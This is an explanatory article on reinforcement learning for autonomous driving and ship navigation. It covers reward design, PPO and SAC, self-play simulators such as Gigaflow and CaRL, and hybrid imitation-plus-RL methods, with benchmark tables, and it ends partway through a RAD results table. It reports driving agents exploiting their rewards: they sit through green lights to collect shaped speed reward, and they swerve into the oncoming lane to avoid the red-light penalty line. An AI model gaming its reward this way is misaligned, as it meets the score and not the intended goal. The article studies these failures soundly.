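# Reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and ship navigation: what it can do and where its safety falls short

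## What is reinforcement learning, and how does it plan motion?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries an action, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. RL became well known through its use in video games and simulated robots, and engineers now also apply it to machines that move among people, such as cars, ships and robot arms.

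In these machines RL mostly does motion planning, which means choosing the path and speed a vehicle or arm will follow over the next seconds or minutes. Perception first turns camera or radar readings into an estimate of what is where, and after planning, low-level control works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces a move from separate modules towards "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network (a function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training) maps sensor readings straight to driving actions.

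The planner in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) outputs a series of waypoints, each a position and heading for the car at a future moment. A low-level controller computes the commands needed to follow them. The car carries out only the first command, and then the planner produces a new series of waypoints from the latest camera images.

Ship engineers divide the work in much the same way, into a guidance system that generates the path, a control system that tracks it and an observer that estimates the ship's state. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) describe a ship by its position, heading and speed, and control it through its acceleration and turning rate. A ship moving at 8 metres per second and turning at half a degree per second travels about 80 metres in ten seconds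 but turns only 5 degrees, so its path has to be planned much further ahead than a car's.

### States, actions and rewards

RL needs the task expressed mathematically as a Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the situation, and an action $a$ is something the agent, the learning system, can choose to do. Transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state, a reward $r$ scores each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Real traffic never fully meets this condition because no sensor can measure the intentions of nearby drivers, so the agent has to act on observations that leave out part of the state.

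The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. One run of the task from its start to success, failure or a time limit is an episode, and the discounted sum of its rewards is the return. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

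The expectation averages over the policy's own random choices and over whatever the rest of the traffic happens to do.

In an invented example, a car is stuck behind a truck at 21 metres per second on a road where its target speed is 30. The reward each second is the car's speed divided by 30, a lane change subtracts 0.3 for discomfort, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Second | Weight | Reward if the car stays | Reward if it changes lane |
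|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 (24 m/s) |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.9 (27 m/s) |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.7 | 1.0 (30 m/s) |
| Return | | 2.41 | 2.58 |

The lane change scores worse than staying behind the truck in the first second but better over four seconds. The four-second result depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the return is 1.31 for staying and 1.15 for changing, so the best policy is to stay behind the truck, even though the traffic and the reward are the same. Whoever sets these numbers is therefore deciding how the car drives, even if they don't think of it that way.

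### How a policy improves

The agent starts without such a table and has to estimate returns from experience. A value function $V(s)$ estimates the expected return from a state onwards, and an action value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the expected return if the agent takes a particular action first. The agent can use one estimate to update another, because the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. In the example, being in the free lane at 24 metres per second is worth 2.42, so the lane change is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 2.42 = 2.58. An agent with a good estimate of that 2.42 can rate the lane change after one second, without waiting for the whole manoeuvre to finish.

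If there are only a few possible actions, the agent can estimate $Q$ for each and choose the one with the highest value. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists planners that do this for overtaking and lane changing on simulated highways. They use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, to choose from a set of discrete motion commands. Steering angles vary continuously, so for those most researchers adjust the policy itself.

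A policy gradient method lets the current policy act for a while, then computes for each action its advantage, the amount by which it did better or worse than the policy's average in that state. It then nudges the network's parameters $\theta$, with a small step size $\eta$, by an average over the $N$ actions it recorded:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

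The gradient term gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a_i$ more probable. The advantage $A_i$ scales that change and reverses it when negative, making the action less probable. For example, if the car changes lane half the time, the state behind the truck is worth about 2.49. Changing lane then has an advantage of about +0.09 and staying has one of about −0.09, so the update makes changing lane more probable.

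It is difficult to decide how far each update should change the policy. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019), a study of ship steering, explains that the gain from an update equals the expected advantage of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy. But the data come from running the old policy in the situations it got into, so they become a poor guide once the new policy behaves very differently.

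Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) deals with this by removing the incentive for large changes. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and stops crediting improvement once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For the car that changed lane half the time, raising the probability above 0.6 in one round of updates brings no further gain, although the policy can still exceed that limit. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82. The version without it averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than a random policy on one task.

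PPO throws its data away after a few passes and collects more, which is expensive when each sample costs simulator time. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, stores past experience in a buffer and reuses it. One network, the critic, learns action values from the buffer; another, the actor, shifts its probabilities towards the actions the critic rates highly. SAC also changes what counts as success. It adds to each reward a term for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

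$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

The aim, in their words, is to "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. Under this objective, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. If we take the two returns in the table as the $Q$ values, the car would change lane 54 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 85 per cent of the time at 0.1.

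### Where exploration comes from

Exploration means trying actions other than the one currently estimated to be best, to learn their effects. Without it, an agent would never discover that another action was better. In practice, agents explore using a few simple methods.

When an agent has a short list of actions, it usually explores by occasionally choosing one at random. If the rate is 5 per cent, it ignores its estimates of the actions' value in one decision out of twenty, and the car may brake or change lane for no reason.

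For continuous controls such as steering, the policy network outputs an average, say 2 degrees, and the agent draws the actual command at random from a bell curve around it. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1 degree, about 95 commands in 100 fall between 0 and 4 degrees. The agent chooses acceleration the same way. Schulman and colleagues let training adjust the standard deviation too, so the commands can become less random as the policy improves.

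The policy's randomness can also shrink too soon. If the policy comes to favor one action by chance, it stops producing the data that would correct it. An entropy bonus counters this by rewarding the agent for keeping its choice of actions random. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.06 for a 99-to-1 choice. PPO can include this bonus as an extra term during training, while SAC makes it part of the objective.

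None of these devices checks whether the action it tries is dangerous.

### Copying an expert, or computing a plan

Imitation learning, one of two established alternatives to RL, trains a policy to copy recorded human or expert behaviour. It needs only the recordings, with no reward function or trial and error. According to Rowe and colleagues, its simplest form, behaviour cloning, remains the dominant way to train end-to-end driving systems.

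Its weakness is that small errors compound. Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb. The human drivers in the recordings rarely let that happen, so the policy has few examples of recovering, its next error is more likely, and the drift grows. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the expert's situations can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. The $T$ is squared because the first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil every step after it. At one error in a thousand, a run of 100 steps would contain 0.1 mistakes on average if errors stayed independent,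 and up to 10 if they compound. In many tasks errors compound less than this, since a driver can often recover within a few steps.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and retrains the learner on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover quickly from mistakes, the expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game, among other tasks. Its drawback is that a person or program must supply all the corrections.

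An RL agent learns to recover from mistakes by making them. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* says that RL agents generalise better to new situations than imitation-trained agents for this reason, but that they often see too few kinds of traffic in training, a problem less common in imitation learning. RL is also slow to learn, often taking billions of simulated steps, according to Rowe and colleagues. Xu and colleagues conclude that its distinctive use in driving is to refine a policy first learned by imitation towards long-term goals such as safety margins and comfort.

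Classical planning, the other alternative to RL, computes each motion when it is needed. Search methods build a path by trying sequences of short manoeuvres until one reaches the goal. Model predictive control treats the next stretch of motion as an optimisation problem, with an explicit model of the vehicle and explicit limits. It solves the problem, carries out the first part of the solution and then solves it again. Krasowski and Althoff point to promising results with several obstacles, including experiments at sea with two other vessels, but also to the computation needed to solve the problem repeatedly. RL does most of its computation during training, so a trained policy needs only one pass through a network per decision. RL is less flexible, however, because an engineer can quickly change a limit in a predictive controller, while an RL policy generally needs more training. RL also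 still depends on a model, in the form of the simulator it trains in.

### Comparing with a recording, or letting the car drive

The simplest way to test a planner is to show it recorded scenes and measure how far its proposed path lies from the one the human driver took. Each new scene puts the car back on the human's path, so errors never accumulate. A planner that drifts 10 centimetres to the left each second scores very well on this measure, but after 20 seconds of driving it would be 2 metres to the left, probably in the next lane. A good overtaking manoeuvre, meanwhile, scores badly if the human driver did not overtake.

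In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next, so the drift becomes visible. Xu and colleagues report that results on recordings often diverge from performance in actual driving, and that the field is therefore moving to closed-loop benchmarks. But in many simulators the other cars replay recorded tracks or follow hand-written rules, so even a closed-loop test may reveal little about how people would respond to being cut off.

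### Safety while learning and safety in use

Safety during training and safety in use are separate requirements for an RL system. During training, the agent can do harm while it is still trying things out. Krasowski and Althoff call random exploration inherently unsafe, and researchers mainly keep it inside simulators. In use, the finished policy has to be safe on a real road or at sea, and a policy that harmed no one during simulated training can still drive badly there.

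Either demand can be a soft constraint or a hard one. A soft constraint is a safety requirement that can be broken, but breaking it reduces the reward. For example, if a collision in the second after a lane change ends the episode and subtracts 10 points, changing lane still has the higher expected return as long as fewer than about 1.5 per cent of attempts end in a crash. The best policy under that reward would therefore change lane to pass a truck even with a 1 per cent risk of a crash. Constrained Markov decision processes are stricter because they cap the expected accumulated cost, but the cap applies to the average, so individual violations can still occur.

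A hard constraint is a requirement that a system, by design, cannot break as long as its stated assumptions hold. Krasowski and Althoff impose one on a ship by checking actions before the agent can choose among them, both in training and in use. They assume, among other things, that there is only one other vessel, that both are on the open sea, and that the ship observes the other vessel's position, heading and speed without error. The guarantee no longer applies if a second vessel is in the area or the radar gives the wrong position for the first.

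## How is a driving policy trained from scratch in simulation?

The amount of driving a simulator can produce strongly affects how well an agent learns to drive without copying anyone. For several years, simulators could not produce much.

### Early work in CARLA

Much of the early research used CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving released in 2017. It models streets and traffic in detail and can render the images a car's cameras would record. Researchers first tried simple reward schemes, such as giving the agent points for forward speed and ending the episode at any infraction. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked only where there was no other traffic. On busier roads the agent got too little guidance, so later researchers added up separate rewards for speed, position, heading and comfort.

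CARLA was also slow. In the 2022 version of its benchmark, starting a new episode can take up to 60 seconds, and an untrained policy that crashes after a few seconds constantly needs new episodes. Jaeger and colleagues rewrote parts of the code to speed it up, but training an existing planner on 10 million samples still took 32 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or about 87 samples a second. Each sample is one decision and its outcome. Earlier teams had trained PPO for driving on between 1 and 10 million samples, 10 to 100 times fewer than were used in the biggest successes in robotics.

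### Self-play in Gigaflow

A simulator runs much faster if it doesn't render images. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such simulator, Gigaflow, built at Apple. It represents roads as flat patches about a metre long and road users as rectangles. The agent receives a list of numbers: its own speed and steering angle, the shape of the nearby road, the way to its next waypoint, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 other road users.

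Eight GPUs run 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and process about 1.2 million decisions a second. A full training run takes under ten days and covers about a trillion decisions and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000. At 87 decisions a second, the same run would take about 365 years.

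Each episode starts with road users at random places on one of eight CARLA maps, which the simulator stretches, skews or flips to make 128 variants. Each road user gets a destination and up to three waypoints on the way. The same policy controls every road user, with no recorded drivers or scripted traffic. This setup, called self-play, means that the rest of the traffic improves as the agent does, and that a single network learns from dozens of drivers at a crowded junction.

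Every 0.3 seconds, the policy picks one of 12 actions for each vehicle. Each action combines one of four changes to forward acceleration with one of three changes to sideways acceleration. The vehicle then earns a point if it has reached a goal and loses points for colliding, leaving the road, crossing a line at a red light or driving uncomfortably. It also earns smaller rewards for keeping to its lane and making progress.

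Gigaflow draws most of the reward weights at random for each vehicle so that they don't all drive the same way. For example, the penalty for running a red light ranges from 0 to 1 point, and the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second ranges from 1 to 4. As a result, some vehicles drive cautiously, many run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives its own vehicle's weights as an input but not those of other vehicles, so it has to learn to drive among vehicles with unknown priorities. After training, an engineer can set the weights for cautious driving without retraining the policy.

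Even with random weights, the traffic would be too well behaved, so the simulator causes up to 5 per cent of the vehicles to be occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10 per cent to brake hard for no reason. It leaves these vehicles' experience out of the training data so that the policy learns to deal with bad drivers without learning to drive badly itself.

Details such as the length of a red light can affect what the policy learns. Red lights in Gigaflow last at most 10 seconds, because an agent that discounts later rewards could learn to run longer ones. The discount factor is 0.999 per decision, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of everything after it by about 3 per cent, and a two-minute wait reduces it by 33 per cent. If all four of a vehicle's goals, worth 4 points in total, lay just beyond the light, the short wait would reduce their value by 0.13 points and the long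 one by 1.32. The larger loss exceeds the maximum penalty for running the light, so even the vehicles penalised most heavily could learn to run two-minute lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy still waits at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

Gigaflow trains its policy with PPO and filters the training samples. Most driving is uneventful, and on an empty straight road every sensible action has an advantage close to zero, so PPO learns almost nothing from it. Gigaflow therefore discards any sample whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1 per cent of a running average of the largest. This removes about 80 per cent of the samples and more than doubles the speed of training. The filter also improved the policy's driving. In shorter trial runs without it, the policy levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes.

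The scale matters because the policy learns some skills only late in training. In one test, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million decisions of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only those on the right got through. Every car merged reliably only after 100 billion.

### How well the Gigaflow policy drives

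Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. On CARLA, the car drives routes of a kilometre or more past staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a car that completes 90 per cent of a route with a factor of 0.6 scores 54. NuPlan recreates 15-second scenes from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and scores progress, safety margins, speed and comfort out of 100. Waymax similarly recreates and scores 8-second scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company.

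| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, traffic that reacts | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

One policy beat all the rivals, which is impressive because researchers had trained or written those planners for the particular benchmark. The result on CARLA is a little less surprising than the other two, since Gigaflow trains on versions of CARLA's maps. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one. They also reviewed all 187 of the policy's collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

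The researchers' best-known figure comes from a separate test inside Gigaflow, in which the cars averaged over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of non-stop driving, before colliding or leaving the road. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco.

But the comparison favours the policy. All 50 vehicles in each world ran the same policy with cautious settings, so a car never met a drunk or distracted driver. Each car made 15 decisions a second instead of three, treated itself as 10 centimetres larger on each side, and did not have to recognise anything from a camera image. The average speed works out at about 20 kilometres an hour. The test does show that the policy almost never makes an unforced error among copies of itself.

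Gigaflow's results have also been hard for others to reproduce. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach using PufferDrive, a fast and similarly stripped-down simulator. They trained on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. Their better policy scored 23 on the Longest6 routes, compared with Gigaflow's 92.

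That policy hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's. It lost points by turning the wrong way at junctions, getting stuck, and breaking the rules at red lights and stop signs. Most of the red-light violations happened because CARLA and the training simulator define running a red light differently. But in about 16 per cent of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get around the line where the penalty applied. They had not trained it to stop at stop signs, because their map doesn't distinguish these from yield signs, and it generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming.

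This repeat of Gigaflow was inexact, because its networks were about a tenth of the size and its better policy had 57 years of driving experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Still, the result suggests that self-play alone doesn't guarantee a good driver, and that much depends on scale, maps and the details of the reward.

### A simpler reward in CaRL

Jaeger and colleagues kept CARLA but changed the reward. They started from Roach, a 2021 planner that other researchers had trained with PPO. Roach uses a shaped reward, which means the agent is rewarded for intermediate behaviour, such as driving at the right speed, as well as for results. Hand-written rules determine the right speed at each moment.

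Reward shaping helps an untrained agent learn, but it can also reward bad driving. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. If the light is red for 50 seconds of every minute, a car that never moves earns 0.83 of the maximum speed reward on average. An agent early in training that drives but holds the right speed only half the time earns 0.5 and may also crash. Jaeger and colleagues found that the agent sometimes learned to sit through green lights and wait for the next red.

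The problem got worse when they tried to speed up training. PPO averages its updates over a mini-batch, a group of samples that it processes together. Running many simulators in parallel gives more samples per hour, but PPO can use them efficiently only with larger mini-batches. Jaeger and colleagues compared the Roach reward with a much simpler one at two sizes, and measured the driving score on a harder version of the Longest6 routes:

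| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many shaped terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the agent trained with the Roach reward got stuck in a local optimum. On many routes it stood still, which earned high rewards for position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more samples removes random variation that would otherwise help the agent escape the local optimum.

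Their own reward at each step $t$ is

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 if the car is obeying a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it isn't. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts a terminal penalty $T$ of 1 point.

If speeding multiplies the reward by 0.5, a car that speeds over 1 per cent of the route gets half a point. A stationary car gets nothing, even when it is waiting at a red light. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car that crashes halfway loses the 50 points it could still have earned, plus a terminal penalty of 1 point. This makes the small penalty more reasonable than it seems, but it also means that a car loses very little by crashing just before the destination.

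The simple reward gives less guidance early in training, which is probably why it did worse with small mini-batches. But it let Jaeger and colleagues train on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as before, with a mini-batch of 16,384, and the driving score rose to 64. The original Roach planner scored 22, and PlanT, a planner trained by imitation, scored 62. PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, scored 73, but it receives advance information about each staged hazard that no real perception system could supply. These scores can't be compared with Gigaflow's 92, because background traffic in the harder version can drive at up to 80 kilometres an hour, two to three times as fast as in the original.

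Jaeger and colleagues then trained the same method, CaRL, on 500 million samples in nuPlan. It scored 91.3 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted. The Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, dropped much further, from 89.6 to 82.7. PDM-Closed, another rule-based planner, scored slightly higher than CaRL, at 92.8 and 92.1, but took 104 milliseconds per decision, compared with CaRL's 14. Gigaflow's policy scored higher than PDM-Closed in reactive traffic, but trained on about 2,000 times as many samples as CaRL.

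*CarPlanner* (2025) describes an approach that is less purely from scratch, because its reward draws on expert driving. It reports beating both imitation-trained and rule-based planners on nuPlan.

### From coordinates to camera images in Gigapixel

Gigaflow and CaRL both assume that the planner is given the position of everything around the car. A planner that works from camera images needs a much larger network, and RL would have to run that network at every one of its many training steps. Rowe and colleagues avoid most of this computation by splitting the training into three stages, using Gigapixel, a simulator they built on PufferDrive.

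The first stage trains a teacher, a small policy with 2.7 million parameters that receives exact positions instead of images. It learns over 25 billion steps by self-play with PPO and randomised reward weights, as in Gigaflow. The starting scenes come from nuPlan recordings, and the pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements, so the method uses human data, although it doesn't train the car to copy human driving.

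In the second stage, a camera-based student learns from the teacher. Gigapixel draws road users as plain boxes, lanes as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres, which lets it run 50,000 agent steps a second on one GPU, where a step is one vehicle's move. The student drives all the vehicles in the scene. In each situation it reaches, the teacher takes over briefly in a copy of the simulation, and the student trains to predict the teacher's path. This is DAgger with a program, rather than a person, supplying the corrections. In a trial with a small network, the student needed about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given level of driving than RL trained directly from images.

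The student has so far seen only boxes, so in the third stage Rowe and colleagues pair real camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes. They freeze the part of the network that plans and retrain only the part that interprets images, until a real photograph produces nearly the same internal signals as the matching drawing. A simpler version of the student scored 33.2 on HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that reconstructs real streets. The score fell to 18.5 without the matching of internal signals, and to 15.8 when they let the planning part change as well.

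In HUGSIM, the full version averaged 50.1 per cent route completion and a driving score of 38.5. The best rival listed, DrivoR with extra training on simulated recovery data called SimScale, scored 38.1. DrivoR is an imitation-trained planner with the same network design.

| HUGSIM driving score | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigapixel student | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |
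| DrivoR with SimScale | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| DrivoR, imitation only | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |

A lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. The more notable result is that a planner that never copied a human path could match those that did. The student does worst, relative to its rivals, in the extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-only planner tends to drive fast in these scenes and so escapes its attackers, while the student gives way and gets stuck. When the two did collide with something, the student was moving at 1.95 metres per second on average and the imitation-only planner at 5.27. A reader who cares about injuries might well prefer the student, even though it scores lower on the benchmark in those scenes.

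### What the scores leave undone

The best camera-based result here averages 50.1 per cent, which leaves about half of the route undriven. The policies that scored above 90 got the location of everything around them from a perception system built by others or from the simulator itself.

The tests are also short. NuPlan's standard set has 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each, less than five hours of driving in total, and a competent human can drive for years without a crash. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, nuPlan doesn't penalise red-light violations, whereas CARLA penalises them almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, a car that followed the recorded human driver's path scored only 80.3 once the other traffic began to react, because a replayed path can't adjust. A score of 90 therefore doesn't show that a planner drives better than a person.

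Gigapixel's simulated world also has no debris, rain or glare, and its teacher has information about vehicles that the student's cameras cannot see. When the teacher brakes for one of these vehicles, the student either learns to brake for something it cannot see or learns nothing from the example. All of these results come from simulators or recorded data, and moving a policy onto a real car raises further problems.

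### Do self-play drivers behave enough like people?

Driving involves conventions as well as skill. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. Copies of the same policy could learn that the longer vehicle always goes first, and this would work perfectly in training. The opposite rule would earn the same return, so the reward doesn't favour whichever rule people use. A human driver who doesn't know the policy's convention may then pull out at the wrong moment.

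*SPACeR* (2025) objects to pure self-play because policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Something similar happened in Sisask and colleagues' tests when their car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set out to train a driver that does not need others to cooperate, and they answer this concern by arguing that random reward weights and erratic drivers prevent the policy from relying on any single convention. They also report that the policy did well in recorded scenes "amidst human drivers". That description is generous, because in the nuPlan and Waymax tests the other cars started from recorded positions, but a formula then controlled their speed, mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead. These cars could brake for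 the policy's car, but the tests did not include drivers who might misread what it was about to do.

A more direct measure is a Waymo challenge that scores how well simulated road users reproduce what people did in recorded scenes. Gigaflow's policy, trained without any human data, scored 0.62. Trajeglish, a model that learned from recordings, scored 0.65, and the recordings themselves score 0.72. The useful range is narrow, because a simulation in which every road user stands still scores 0.50. Gigaflow did well on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On matching human speeds it scored only 0.26, against 0.56 for the recordings, and a car moving at an unexpected speed makes other drivers misjudge gaps.

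Pedestrians are another weak point. Gigaflow models a pedestrian as a very small vehicle, steered by the same equations as a truck, so it cannot step sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* (October 2026) describes self-play in which vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own way of moving, rewards and goals, still without any human recordings. That should make the simulated pedestrians move more like people, although their decisions still come from a hand-written reward.

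The other remedy is to put some human data back. An earlier method, human-regularised PPO, uses a small set of recorded drives to pull the policy towards human habits as it trains. *SPACeR* instead uses a large model of human driving to reward the policy for behaving as people do, and reports results competitive with the best imitation-trained policies. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) also argues for using a small amount. Rowe and colleagues, who deliberately did without human paths, expect the most capable real-world policies to combine reinforcement learning with human data.

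The case for using some human data seems strong. Self-play is good at producing the near misses and recoveries that recordings lack, but it cannot reveal which of several workable habits people on a particular road have.

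## What does reinforcement learning add to models that copy human driving?

Engineers usually combine human data with RL by first training a planner to copy recorded human drivers. They then let it drive in a closed-loop simulator and use rewards to correct what it does badly there.

Simple imitation leaves plenty to correct because it has no separate penalty for a crash. Suppose a human driver passes a parked van with 20 centimetres to spare. Simple imitation treats a planner that passes 30 centimetres further out and one that passes 30 centimetres further in as equally wrong, because both are the same distance from the recorded path, even though the second one hits the van.

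### Why starting from a copy needs less exploration

An untrained agent seldom does anything well enough to learn from. Suppose a merge takes ten good decisions, and only one of 12 possible actions is good each time. An agent choosing at random would succeed about once in 62 billion attempts. A model that copies human driving and picks the good action nine times in ten would succeed in about 35 per cent of attempts. Real merges are more forgiving, but the difference is still very large. The model that copies human driving succeeds and fails often enough for RL to compare the two.

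Human data also makes the reward easier to write. If the planner has already learned to keep its lane and follow a queue of traffic, the reward can mainly address problems that copying doesn't fix, such as collisions.

The planner mostly explores variations on what people do. This helps it follow local conventions, but it may never find a good response to an emergency if no recorded driver responded that way.

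### Waymo's early test

Researchers at Waymo and Google were among the first to try this with a large amount of real driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on both objectives together instead of one after the other:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

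The first term is the expected return. The second is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the actions that people took in the recordings $D$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this imitation term. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but where the recordings have no examples, the policy has to rely on the reward. The RL algorithm is SAC, and training made eight RL updates for every imitation update.

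The reward subtracts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. For example, if the gap to another vehicle is 40 centimetres, the penalty is 0.6 points. The main version does not reward progress, comfort or obeying traffic rules, so the policy has to learn these from the recordings.

The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Most were uneventful, so Lu and colleagues found the hard ones by training a classifier to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's own planners drove them. All the policies below trained on the hardest 10 per cent. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and its progress is the distance it covers compared with the human driver.

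| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it to make whole drives resemble human ones. It is the strongest alternative to the combined method, which had 38 per cent fewer failures on the hardest scenes. Over all scenes, the combined method did no better, and the small difference between the two was within the variation between training runs. RL therefore helped most on the hardest scenes, where human examples were scarce.

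The combined policy also travelled less distance, and some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. In a separate trial, Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car travel noticeably farther without many more failures.

The other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react, which makes the failures harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each of the two best methods by cause. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, compared with six for closed-loop imitation, another road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked in these cases. The combined policy clipped objects with its side eight times, compared with 16 for closed-loop imitation, as one would expect from a policy that is penalized for leaving small gaps.

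### RAD and its reconstructed streets

Like Gigaflow's policy, the Waymo policy received a list of positions. Training a policy on camera images with RL requires a simulator that can produce realistic images from wherever the car goes. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one from recordings of real streets. They work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics, a Chinese driving technology company.

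Their simulator uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded camera images, and can then draw the scene from positions the camera never occupied. These new images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so an episode ends if the car strays too far.

RAD first trains a network to recognise lanes and road users, then to drive by copying 2,000 hours of human driving. It then applies RL in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense, risky traffic. The policy chooses a sideways and a forward movement for the next half-second. It loses reward for hitting a moving object, hitting a stationary one, straying from the human driver's path or pointing in the wrong direction. The RL stage alternates between PPO updates and further imitation.

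Gao and colleagues tested different mixtures of RL and imitation on another 337 scenes. Every version had already learned to copy human driving before the final stage, including the one that used only RL in that stage.

| Final stage of training | Collision ratio | Distance from human path | Forward jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 | 3.93 |
| RL only | 0.143 | 0.345 | 4.20 |
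| 4 RL steps per imitation step | 0.089 | 0.257 | 4.50 |
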